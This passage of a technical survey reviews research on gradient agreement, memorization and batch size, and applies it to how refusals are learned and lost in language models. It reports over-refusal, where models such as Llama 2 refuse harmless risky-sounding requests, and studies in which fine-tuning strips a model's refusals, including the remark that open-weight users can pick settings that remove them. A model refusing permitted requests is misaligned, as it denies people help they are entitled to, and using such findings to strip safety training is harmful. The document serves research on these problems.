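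Agreement also depends on when it is measured. In most of Chatterjee and Zielinski's experiments, it rose and then fell whether the data were real or random, so they attribute the pattern to optimization rather than generalization. Even on random data, agreement can be very high for the first few steps, because all the examples push a badly initialized network toward more reasonable settings. High agreement may also come from layers that build on memorized features. A good comparison would therefore measure each layer separately and include a matching run on random data, in addition to using networks with similar training losses.

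The layer-by-layer explanation of AlexNet is plausible, but Chatterjee and Zielinski arrived at it after seeing the anomaly. A stricter test would set a rule in advance, such as always using the layer with the least gradient agreement. That rule might also fail when the images are real and only the labels are random, since the first layer could still learn edges and colours that many images share.

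### Removing directions that few examples support

Agreement could correlate with generalization because good data produce both. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore also kept the data fixed and changed how training combines the gradients. If memorization depends on gradient directions that only a few examples share, suppressing those directions should reduce memorization.

They first did this by clipping the gradients. For each parameter, they took the gradients from a batch of 100 examples and pulled the most extreme values in toward the rest, so that a few unusual examples couldn't dominate the average. They tested this on small networks learning to recognize handwritten digits, with anywhere from none to all of the labels randomized. The more they clipped, the less the networks overfitted. When they clipped the eight highest and eight lowest values, training accuracy stayed below what a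 network would reach by learning only the correct labels. With strong clipping, though, training sometimes became unstable and accuracy fell.

Clipping requires the gradient of every example, which is impractical for ImageNet. Their alternative needs less computation. It splits the data for each update into three groups of 256 images, averages the gradients within each group, and updates each parameter using the median of the three averages. If the averages are 0, 0 and 3, the median is 0 and the mean is 1, so using the median removes a change that appears in only one group. A control run used the mean and was otherwise identical. Zielinski and colleagues had introduced optimizers that suppress weakly supported directions in 2020, and *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues, 2026) describes that work as the first large-scale confirmation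 of the coherent gradients hypothesis.

On ordinary ImageNet, the median reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 47.15 to 43.34 percentage points. When half the training images were noise, it reduced the gap from 77.13 to 25.90 points, because the network trained with the median learned the real images but not the noise, whereas the control learned both. When all the images were noise, the control memorized all of them, while the median network learned none.

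This is good causal evidence that memorization uses weakly supported directions, but weaker evidence that suppressing them improves performance on new images. With half the images replaced, the control fitted practically all its training data, so its 77-point gap implies a test accuracy of about 23%. The median network fitted less than half, so its 26-point gap implies a test accuracy of at most about 24%. The gap shrank almost entirely because training accuracy fell. On ordinary ImageNet, both networks fitted nearly all their training data, and the same arithmetic implies that test accuracy rose from about 53% to at most 57%. By analogy, applying this method to safety training might produce a model that memorizes fewer of its training requests but refuses hardly any more new ones.

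### Large comparisons of generalization measures

Experiments with random data may reveal little about ordinary networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, warn that randomizing different shares of the labels changes the dataset artificially, so a measure that does well in such a test may fail in typical use. Developers more often choose between networks trained on the same real data with different settings.

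Jiang and colleagues studied that situation by training more than 10,000 networks on two image datasets. They varied seven settings, including network depth, learning rate and batch size, and stopped training each network at the same loss. They checked how well each of 40 measures ranked the networks by generalization gap. A perfect ranking would score 1, a completely reversed one −1, and an uninformative one about 0.

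Jiang and colleagues also calculated separate scores for groups of networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged them, because a single overall ranking can be misleading. In their example, a measure that detects a network's depth but is otherwise random gets 0.36 on the overall ranking and only 0.11 on the average. The best measure based on sharpness, or how easily changes to the parameters raise the loss, scored 0.52 on this average. They concluded more cautiously that gradient noise "can be predictive". But they measured the amount of noise, not its size relative to the average gradient, so their result is only indirect evidence about agreement.

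*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) later made the search for one reliable measure look less promising. It examined 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, using 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure had at least one change of settings for which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization.

*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the usefulness of gradient variance depends on the network's architecture, and recommends combining the variance with the curvature of the loss. In this account, a sharply curved direction may be harmless if the gradients vary little along it, while a flat direction with highly variable gradients may be harmful.

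In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with corrupted and perturbed test images. They grouped gradient variance with other measures of training dynamics, such as gradient size. Several measures in this group predicted generalization poorly on clean images but were more informative on altered ones.

A further test used each measure to pick the network with the smallest gap between its training accuracy and its accuracy on altered images. A score of 0 meant the pick was the best network available, and 1 meant it was the worst. The training-dynamics measures averaged 0.22, compared with 0.39 for random choice. Picking the network with the highest accuracy on held-out clean images scored 0.18, and the best sharpness measure scored 0.13. The 0.22 average combines several measures, so it doesn't show how well gradient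 noise alone performs. Nakai and colleagues also found that many measures ranked networks no better than chance when only the learning rate differed. They tested three kinds of image classifier and no language models.

### Training for unfamiliar kinds of data

Other researchers have used GSNR to change training, aiming to improve results on unfamiliar kinds of data. One standard test, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Researchers train a network on three of these styles and test it on the fourth, repeating this for each style. A network that relies on photographic texture, for example, will do badly on sketches.

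In *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters*, Michalkiewicz, Faraki and colleagues (2023) temporarily switched off the parts of the network with the highest GSNR at each training step. They compared this with switching off parts at random and with choosing parts by gradient size.

| Training method | Average accuracy on the unseen style |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.5% |
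| Switching off random parts | 79.2% |
| Switching off parts with the largest gradients | 83.2% |
| Switching off parts with the highest GSNR | 84.4% |
| The same, with the network learning how much to switch off | 85.8% |

The full method gained 6.3 points over plain training, but GSNR accounts for only part of this. Choosing which parts to switch off by gradient size gained 3.7 points, and choosing them by GSNR instead added another 1.3. With three other ways of switching parts off, GSNR beat gradient size by between 0.1 and 1 point. Most of the benefit came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 84.4%. Accuracy on photographs fell slightly.

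Michalkiewicz and colleagues suppressed the parameters with the highest GSNR, yet the network's average GSNR rose above that of plain training. It's possible that the strongest features are shortcuts and that broad agreement across the rest of the network still helps.

If two parameters have gradients of the same typical size, the balancing optimizer from Cho and colleagues takes a larger step on the one with the higher GSNR. Its accuracy on the unseen kind of data averaged 66.9% over five datasets, compared with 63.3% for Adam, a standard optimizer, and 62.9% for plain gradient descent.

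The strongest competitor averaged 65.3%, and most of the 1.6-point lead over it came from a single dataset of wildlife photographs. Without that dataset, the lead shrinks to 0.4 points. Cho and colleagues also took the results for the other optimizers from an earlier paper that used the same protocol, instead of running them again.

They also measured the one-step ratio during training. On a dataset of everyday photographs from four sources, their optimizer had the ratio closest to 1 and the highest accuracy. But sharpness-aware minimization, which searches for parameters where the loss is flat, had a poor ratio on this dataset and still slightly outperformed both Adam and plain gradient descent, so the ratio didn't rank the optimizers correctly.

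Both approaches beat plain training, but one suppresses parameters with high GSNR and the other gives them relatively more weight. The results therefore show that information about gradient agreement can be useful to an optimizer, but not that more agreement leads to better performance on unfamiliar data.

Networks that simulate fluids provide a different kind of test because the correct rule is known. The same equations govern the flow at every moment and from every starting condition, so a network that had learned them should have gradients that agree across times and starting conditions. Amarel and colleagues found that two common network designs lacked this agreement despite low test error. Training on one moment affected predictions mainly for nearby moments, and training on one class of starting conditions had almost no effect on predictions for the others. They conclude that the networks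 learned separate local rules, but they base this largely on the gradient measurements, so they assume a connection between agreement and generalization more than they test it.

### Language models

*Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* (Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues) proposes a mechanism for language models similar to that of the coherent gradients theory, in which shared gradients lead to solutions that generalize. The paper tests this idea on circuits, groups of network components that carry out an operation together, and reports that shared gradients can explain how they emerge. This makes the theory more plausible for language models, but explaining how a circuit forms is different from predicting how well a particular model's behaviour will carry over to new prompts.

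Gradients in language models can also agree because two training examples share an answer format, such as a single letter for a multiple-choice question, even if they have nothing else in common. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) separates format from task by putting the same questions into different answer formats. This produces 35 datasets, which allow either the task or the format to be changed while the other stays fixed. The method compares the directions of gradients from 64 examples per dataset. It leaves out the parameters that convert tokens to and from the model's internal representations, so that shared vocabulary can't make the gradients look alike.

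The comparison also corrects for noise within each dataset. Suppose gradients from two different datasets have an average cosine of 0.1, and gradients from the same dataset have an average cosine of 0.2. Dividing 0.1 by the square root of 0.2 × 0.2 gives 0.5. On average, then, the two datasets would change the model in fairly similar ways, although individual examples are noisy. The same calculation could compare refusals in the training data with refusals of unfamiliar requests. That comparison would be more relevant to the breadth claim than agreement within the training set.

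We can also measure memorization more directly. The standard score for an example is the probability that a model trained with it gets it right, minus the probability for a model trained without it. If these are 95% and 15%, the score is 0.8, and the model has mostly memorized the example. If they are 95% and 90%, the score is 0.05, and the model learned nearly everything it needed from other examples. This score quantifies the test of leaving out one training request. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) notes that calculating it exactly takes a prohibitive amount of computation because it requires retraining from scratch after removing each example.

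Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, developed a substitute that takes less compute and applies to deep networks in general. For each example, they add up the gradient of the loss with respect to the input over the course of training. This gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the example, not how training on the example would change the parameters. The total correlates strongly with the standard memorization score, can be up to 100,000 times more efficient to compute, and helps find mislabelled examples. But it doesn't measure agreement, because it doesn't compare the gradients of different examples.

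The strongest predictions of generalization in language models come from a measure that uses no gradients. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on mathematics problems with worked solutions. During training, they checked whether the model could solve each problem before it began to copy the exact steps of the given solution. They call the share it could solve the "pre-memorization training accuracy". For example, if a model ends training with nearly every training problem correct but had solved only 60% of them before it started copying their solutions, the measure predicts an accuracy of about 60% on new problems.

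Across two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, two sets of mathematics problems and various training settings, this measure explained at least 90% of the variation in test accuracy. An earlier version of the paper, *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024), reports that the predicted and actual accuracies were nearly equal when an adjustable threshold in the definition was set suitably. For individual problems, the measure also indicated whether the model's answer was robust to rewording the question. When Kang and colleagues focused new data collection on low-scoring problems, the models needed only about half to two-thirds as much training data as with ordinary sampling.

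These results set a high standard for gradient measures, but the method would be hard to apply to refusals. It works for mathematics because a correct solution can be written in many ways, so researchers can distinguish a model that copies from one that works out the answer. If every training example ends in "I can't help with that", a model that has learned a general rule produces the same words as one that has memorized the examples. Applying the method to safety training would require varied refusals that give reasons, and a way to judge whether those reasons fit the request.

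## What batch-size studies say about gradient noise

Developers can adjust the noise in each training step through the batch size alone, without changing the data or the model. If disagreement between gradients makes learning narrow or fragile, less noise might make it broader or more durable. Most research on batch size is about training faster, but it also provides evidence about how well a measured noise scale predicts what happens in training.

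### The critical batch size

Averaging *b* independent per-example gradients keeps the mean gradient *G* and divides the variance *V* by *b*. McCandlish and colleagues calculated how much progress one step can make with the noise that remains. In the simplest case, the loss curves equally in every direction, with curvature *h*. A step of size ε along the batch gradient then changes the expected loss by about

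−ε|*G*|² + ½ε²*h*(|*G*|² + *V*/*b*)

The first term is the progress from moving downhill. The second is the cost of curvature, which grows with the length of the step, and noise makes the batch gradient longer on average. With the best choice of ε, the loss falls by

|*G*|²/(2*h*) × 1/(1 + *B*/*b*)

where *B* is the gradient noise scale. The first factor is the progress a noise-free step would make. If every step achieves only 1/(1 + *B*/*b*) of that, training needs 1 + *B*/*b* times as many steps. For a full training run, the model becomes

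*S* = *S*ₘᵢₙ (1 + *C*/*b*)

Here *S* is the number of steps needed to reach a chosen loss, *S*ₘᵢₙ is the number needed with very large batches, and *C* is the critical batch size. Researchers find *C* by fitting this curve to runs with different batch sizes. The theory predicts that *C* will be close to the noise scale averaged over the run.

Suppose *C* is 1,000 and *S*ₘᵢₙ is also 1,000. The number of examples processed is the number of steps times the batch size.

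| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million |

Raising the batch size from 100 to 1,000 cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5 and requires less than twice as many examples. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the remaining steps by only 45% and requires 5.5 times as many examples. At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples.

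The factor 1/(1 + *B*/*b*) has the same form as the one-step generalization ratio, *R* = 1/(1 + *B*/*n*), with the batch size *b* in place of the training-set size *n*. Putting the entire training set into every batch removes all the noise from batching but does not change *R*. For example, Chatterjee and Zielinski's toy model averages all four training examples at every step, so it has no batch noise, yet it still memorizes the random dataset.

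McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on image recognition, image generation, language modelling and games, tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size. The critical batch size ranged from about 20, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million, for the video game Dota 2. The noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within a factor of 10.

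The noise scale also typically grew by a factor of ten or more during training. One reason is that the mean gradient shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum, while the variance stays roughly the same. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) gives a more intuitive explanation. An image classifier first learns edges and textures, which appear in almost every picture, so a few pictures are enough to work out what to change. Later it learns about cats and dogs, when each picture contributes something different. Among small language models trained on the same text, larger ones ended with higher noise scales, but only because they reached a lower loss. A learning rate that is too low also inflates the noise scale.

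Early evidence on generalization gives little support to the idea that less noise makes learning broader. McCandlish and colleagues cite papers in which large batches reached a good training loss but a worse test loss. They also cite a later study that found no such gap once the researchers tuned the other settings properly.

### Measurements in large language models

Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size of large language models directly, using checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo, a family of open models. From each checkpoint, they trained several runs with different batch sizes for 2 billion tokens each, scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch size whose final loss was at most 0.01 above that of any smaller batch size.

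In models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and it followed a similar course over training only in the smaller model. Merrill and colleagues concluded that the noise scale is not a reliable substitute for measuring the critical batch size.

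The difference in definitions doesn't explain this gap, because it should make Merrill and colleagues' figure the smaller of the two. A batch at McCandlish and colleagues' critical size needs twice the minimum number of examples, whereas Merrill and colleagues looked for the largest batch that needs almost no extra examples. Their arbitrarily chosen tolerance of 0.01 may hide some inefficiency late in training, when the loss falls slowly. The optimizer probably matters too. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that Adam has a much larger critical batch size than gradient descent with momentum, which would contribute to a gap in the direction Merrill and colleagues observed.

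A longer experiment supports the direct measurements. Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model on 608 billion tokens, starting with batches of 1,024 documents and doubling the batch size twice as the critical batch size grew. This run took 43% fewer steps than one that kept the batch size at 1,024, and its loss was slightly lower. A run that used batches of 4,096 documents from the start also did well, but its loss was slightly higher than both after a final stage in which the learning rate fell to zero.

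They also tested these three models on the correct answers to standard question-answering datasets, which comes closer to a test of breadth. The model trained with the smallest batches throughout did best (1.000 bits per byte, where lower is better), followed by the one with growing batches (1.008) and the one with the largest batches (1.019). These differences are small and come from single runs. All the runs processed the same amount of text, so the large-batch model took a quarter as many steps. Still, the lower noise per step from larger batches didn't make the model better at these tasks.

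The noise scale still correctly measures how much gradients disagree in OLMo, but that measurement doesn't justify conclusions about how training will proceed.

### Batch size in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds another complication because the model produces its own training data. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied networks that train repeatedly on stored past experience to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. Across a set of simulated control tasks, the critical batch size did not correlate with the best batch size.

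The best batch size depended instead on how many training steps the network took for each new piece of experience, with more steps favoring smaller batches. Rybkin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since larger batches make the network go over the same stored data more often. They found that smaller batches reduced overfitting on several tasks. The same could happen in safety training if a developer makes many passes over a small set of refusals. Larger batches would remove noise, but the extra repetition might encourage memorization.

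Two studies from 2026 tested batch size in the reinforcement learning of language models. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In this method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes an answer more probable if it scores above the group's average. They used batches of 64 to 4,096 problems with eight answers each, and raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

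Models trained with batches of 64 to 1,024 problems reached nearly the same accuracy on competition problems after the same number of training answers. Models trained with batches of 2,048 and 4,096 departed from this pattern. The gradient's length changed in a similar way. When noise dominates, doubling the batch should shrink the gradient's length to 0.71 of its previous value. The smaller batches came close to this, but going from 2,048 to 4,096 problems shrank it only to 0.82.

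This gives a rough estimate of the noise scale. The squared length of a batch gradient averages |*G*|² + *V*/*b*. Assuming the signal and noise were otherwise the same in both runs, a ratio of 0.82 implies a noise scale of about 3,700 problems. That corresponds to a coherence score of about 0.0003, so a language model can learn mathematics well even when gradients from different problems are barely aligned.

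The curves match because the higher learning rate offsets the larger batch, so they don't prove that noise is harmless. Training takes fewer but longer steps, and the total random movement over the run stays about the same. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 128 to 256 problems without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same accuracy. Comparing batch sizes can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether the learning rate changes too.

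### Noise and systematic error

Larger batches can't correct a gradient that is wrong on average. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem by comparing GRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. The critic's predictions can make gradients less noisy because training doesn't rely entirely on each attempt's final outcome. But wrong predictions can shift the average gradient away from the direction that would most increase the reward.

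Wei and colleagues measure how close a batch gradient comes to the true direction by its cosine, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a perpendicular direction. They approximate the expected cosine as

*c* / √(1 + *B*/*b*)

where *c* is the cosine between the method's average gradient and the true one, and *B* is the method's noise scale. As the batch grows, the square root approaches 1 and the expected cosine approaches *c*, but it can't go higher.

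For example, suppose a method with a critic has *c* = 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, and a method without one has *c* = 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. With a batch of 10, the expected cosine is 0.24 with the critic and 0.10 without it. With a batch of 1,500, both are 0.77. With a batch of 10,000, the critic lowers the expected cosine from 0.95 to 0.80.

Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, a swinging pendulum and a running robot. They estimated the true gradient from about two million attempts. The formula's median error was 0.015 for the pendulum and 0.003 for the robot. In the robot task, every version of PPO had a less accurate average direction than GRPO, but PPO was less noisy in most comparisons. The noise scale rose steeply with task length. For GRPO in the robot task, it rose from 144 with 5 actions per attempt to 4,032 with 200.

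Their results with language models fit this explanation. On mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16 answers, but GRPO led or tied with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On longer tasks in which the model operated a computer through typed commands, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and the methods tied at 2,048. Wei and colleagues didn't measure gradients in the language models, so the explanation is less certain there than in the control tasks.

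Safety training has its own sources of systematic error. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to any reply that contains an apology, even if burglary instructions follow it. Averaging over a million replies won't remove this error, because it raises the score of every apologetic reply. Larger batches would just train the model to apologize in a more efficient way. Something similar can happen in supervised fine-tuning if every refusal in the dataset opens with the same words. The gradients from different examples then all push the model toward that opening, and reducing noise doesn't make its response depend more on the request.

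### A test for safety training

If gradient noise made safety training shallow, larger batches should make refusals broader or more durable at the same number of steps. The number of steps matters because it affects how far the parameters move. Suppose a developer uses plain gradient descent with step size λ and batch size *b* for *T* steps, and the mean gradient *G* and the per-example gradient variance *V* stay roughly constant. The mean gradient moves the parameters a distance of λ*T*|*G*|, and the noise moves them a typical distance of λ√(*TV*/*b*) in a random direction.

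Suppose the developer raises the batch size from 16 to 256. If the number of steps stays the same, the movement along the mean gradient is unchanged and the random movement falls to a quarter, which isolates the effect of noise. If the number of examples stays the same instead, the developer takes one sixteenth as many steps, and both kinds of movement fall to a sixteenth. Any difference between the models could then come from less noise or from less training.

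Holding the number of steps fixed creates a different problem, because larger batches use more data. In 500 steps, a batch size of 16 uses 8,000 examples and a batch size of 256 uses 128,000. If the developer has only 8,000 different refusals, the large-batch model trains on each one 16 times and may memorize them. If the developer collects 128,000, the large-batch model trains on a greater variety of requests, which could broaden its refusals regardless of the noise. A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same large batches, add artificial noise to one model's gradients, and compare how broad and durable their refusals are at equal training loss.

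If the two models did equally well, that would be evidence against batch noise as the cause, but it wouldn't rule out memorization, since a model can memorize its training set without batch noise.

A limited search of a large preprint archive found no direct test of the prediction, that is, no study that varied batch size while teaching a model refusal or honesty. Such a study may still exist.

### When later fine-tuning erodes safety

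More is known about batch size in fine-tuning that follows safety training. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, took models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on harmless instructions and answers. With the default settings, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 examples, complied with 83 of 520 harmful requests, an attack success rate of 16.0%. With the best settings they found, it complied with 24, or 4.6%, and scored slightly higher on following ordinary instructions. On Alpaca, a larger dataset, better settings reduced the attack success rate from 18.5% to 8.1% but slightly lowered the instruction-following score.

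Kim and colleagues found that larger batches and lower learning rates generally preserved more refusals. Adding together the gradients from more batches before each update did too, but this is another way of making the batch larger, so it isn't independent evidence.

These experiments don't separate the effect of gradient noise from that of the amount of training. One pass through Dolly takes about 900 steps with a batch size of 16 and 56 with a batch size of 256. Kim and colleagues gave slower-learning models extra passes, but even five passes with the larger batch take about 280 steps. The large-batch models may have kept their refusals because their parameters moved less.

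Several of their other results fit that explanation. Models whose parameters had moved further from the original tended to have higher attack success rates. Averaging a fine-tuned model's parameters equally with the original's brought the rate below 3%. Kim and colleagues also kept a running average of the parameters during training, which holds the model closer to its starting point, and the rate on Dolly fell to 2.7%. However, at a learning rate of 0.00002, training for more passes lowered the attack success rate from 15.6% to 8.6%, when it should have risen if every additional step did damage.

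Noise alone may weaken a model's refusals. When Kim and colleagues added random noise directly to a model's parameters, it stopped refusing at noise levels where its ordinary abilities were declining only slowly. They added noise to all the parameters, though, and the noise in real gradients may be concentrated in directions that matter either more or less for refusal.

The best settings preserved refusals of plain requests much better than refusals of disguised ones. These are the attack success rates for three models after fine-tuning on Dolly:

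| Model | Plain requests, default settings | Plain requests, best settings | Disguised requests, default settings | Disguised requests, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | 16.0% | 4.6% | 57.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 63.5% | 13.3% | 83.1% | 66.7% |
| Phi, 3 billion | 49.0% | 18.3% | 80.0% | 65.7% |

Kim and colleagues don't report the rates before fine-tuning alongside these, so some of the failures on disguised requests may predate it. Gentler fine-tuning can preserve existing refusals, but there is no reason to expect it to extend them to kinds of requests that safety training never taught the model to refuse.

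Other work confirms that the learning rate matters. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven tasks with learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate reduced safety substantially more in all three models and on most of the tasks. It also usually produced better task accuracy, so a user who tunes only for accuracy could choose it without knowing that it makes the model less safe. The model with the weakest refusals initially lost substantial safety even at the lower rate.

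Small differences between settings are hard to trust without repeated runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports surprisingly large variation in safety scores after changes to the fine-tuning setup that seem minor. The fall from 16.0% to 4.6% is large, but a difference of one or two percentage points between neighbouring batch sizes could be chance.

All these experiments concern noise in the later training, so they don't test whether gradient agreement during *safety* training makes refusals durable. They do show that durability could depend heavily on the later settings. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning Llama 2 on ten examples designed to make it completely obedient raised its attack success rate to 45.8% with the default settings but left it at 0% with the best ones. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose safer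 settings, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can choose whichever settings remove its refusals.

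## What gradients look like in refusal training

The gradient explanation of fragile refusals assumes that the gradients of different refusal examples disagree. Two studies from 2026 measured refusal gradients in language models, and their results suggest the opposite. Neither study calculated GSNR or the coherence score, but both measured related quantities.

### Restoring refusals with one example

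Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, started with models that already refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, which removed nearly all its refusals. Then they trained it on a single refusal for ten passes. The request asked how to bypass system security checks, and the reply was "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." These are the attack success rates on 330 other harmful requests:

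| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Using 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100 barely changed the last column. GPT-4.1 went from 96.4% to 0%, though it needed ten refusals, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. Models that had also learned to write database queries could still do so after the repair.

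If a model stored its refusals separately, a refusal about security checks shouldn't bring back refusals about bombs and fraud. But all these models had learned to refuse before the experiment. The harmful examples may have suppressed that ability without erasing it, in which case the single refusal reactivated it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how a model first learns to refuse.

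An algorithm also picked the refusal from 256 candidates, and other refusals worked less well. In a Llama 2 model whose attack success rate had risen to 95.2%, a refusal about illegal activity lowered the rate to 0.6%, but one about malware lowered it only to 16.4%. Zhang and colleagues tested the repaired models' other abilities on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, but not on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model that had started refusing those as well would have looked fully repaired.

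To explain why one example is enough, they examined its gradient using singular values. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into simple patterns, each with a size called its singular value. The squares of these values add up to the squared length of the gradient. If the squares were 6, 3 and 1, the top two patterns would account for 90% of the total.

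For a single refusal, the top 20 patterns made up 86% of the total in Llama 2, 92% in Llama 3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen. These matrices have thousands of possible patterns, so the gradient is close to "low rank", meaning that a few patterns make up most of it. These shares describe one example's gradient, not how similar the gradients of different examples are. The concentration also may not be specific to safety, because each token contributes at most one pattern to a weight matrix's gradient, so a short example has few patterns whatever its subject. Zhang and colleagues describe the shares for safety gradients as the highest but give no figures for other kinds of text.

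They also compared the single refusal's patterns with those of the average gradient over all the refusals. Their similarity score is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one set lies entirely inside the other. The general refusal that matched best scored 0.85 in Llama 2, 0.88 in Llama 3.1, 0.91 in Mistral and 0.94 in Qwen. Another general refusal, to a question about how to cause damage, scored between 0.75 and 0.90.

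Chance alone can produce a high score if the sets of directions are large enough. This Llama 2 model has a width of 4,096 dimensions, so two random sets of 20 directions would have an expected score of 0.005. If one of the sets had 2,048 directions, the expected score would be 0.5. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of directions they compared, so it's hard to tell how far above chance their scores are.

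### Harmful and harmless prompts with the same refusals

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, compared the gradients of many examples, which comes closer to measuring agreement. They used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and three groups of 200 examples. The first group paired harmful prompts with refusals, the second paired harmless prompts with the same refusals, assigned at random, and the third paired those harmless prompts with helpful answers.

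For each group, they made a matrix with one example's gradient in each row. A large singular value means that many gradients lie along the same direction, so the singular values describe what the examples have in common. They calculated how much of the gradients' total squared length lay in the top ten directions.

Then they subtracted the group's mean gradient from every row and repeated the calculation. If every refusal pushed the model in the same direction and the gradients otherwise had nothing in common, this subtraction would remove the concentration.

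| Examples | Share in top ten directions | Share after subtracting the mean | Implied coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with refusals | 78% | 59% | 0.46 to 0.78 |
| Harmless prompts with the same refusals | 57% | 32% | 0.37 to 0.57 |
| Harmless prompts with helpful answers | 29% | 24% | 0.07 to 0.29 |

Chen and colleagues don't report the last column, but their percentages imply it. The coherence score α is the mean gradient's share of the total squared length, so subtracting the mean leaves 1 − α. For harmful prompts with refusals, the top ten directions hold 59% of this remainder. Putting the mean back can add at most α to what ten directions hold, so

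0.78 ≤ 0.59(1 − α) + α

which gives α ≥ 0.46. The mean also lies along a single direction, and no single direction can hold more than the top ten do together, so α is at most 0.78.

These scores are several hundred times higher than the α of about 0.0008 that Chatterjee and Zielinski's network had when its agreement on photographs peaked, though the two settings are too different for an exact comparison. An α of 0.46 corresponds to a gradient noise scale of about 1.2. With 200 training examples, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a one-step generalization ratio above 0.99, so nearly all the benefit of a training step should carry over to new examples from the same source.

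For this model and these refusals, the premise of the gradient explanation is wrong. Refusal gradients are more consistent across examples than the gradients of ordinary helpful answers, which counts against the claim that refusals are fragile because the model memorized them one by one. The model could still memorize some examples later in training, once it has learned what they share and only their differences remain to be learned. Honesty data could also behave differently, since the right answer depends on what the model has learned.

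### Over-refusal

Strong agreement predicts wide generalization, and refusals do often generalize widely. Sometimes they spread too far, and the model rejects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user complained in crude language that a project had been cancelled, and Llama 2 replied with advice about communicating professionally. Llama 2 answered only 26% of the requests in a difficult set that sound risky but are harmless.

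Chen and colleagues connect this to gradient agreement by giving each such request two possible replies, a refusal and a helpful answer. Let *r* be the gradient of the loss on the refusal, *h* the gradient of the loss on the helpful answer, and *G* the average gradient from harmful prompts with refusals. A small training step of size λ on the harmful prompts changes the model's preference for refusing the harmless request by about

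λ(*r* − *h*) · *G*

If *G* points more toward *r* than toward *h*, learning to refuse harmful prompts also makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless one. In three models, a condition that guarantees this for small steps held for 70% to 84% of the harmless requests, and that share didn't decline over five passes of training. However, the formula's predictions of the size of the effect correlated only weakly (0.24 to 0.37) with the changes that a real step produced.

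Stronger evidence comes from an intervention by Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 2 on a mixture that included risky-sounding harmless requests with helpful answers. Ordinary training raised the share of difficult harmless requests the model answered to 66%. When they removed the top ten refusal directions from the gradients of those helpful answers, the share rose to 72%. Removing ten random directions instead lowered it to 60%, and removing the top ten directions derived from ordinary harmless prompts lowered it to 51%. Removing the refusal directions hardly changed the model's safety score on harmful requests (95% against 96%). Those directions therefore seem to have a specific role in over-refusal.

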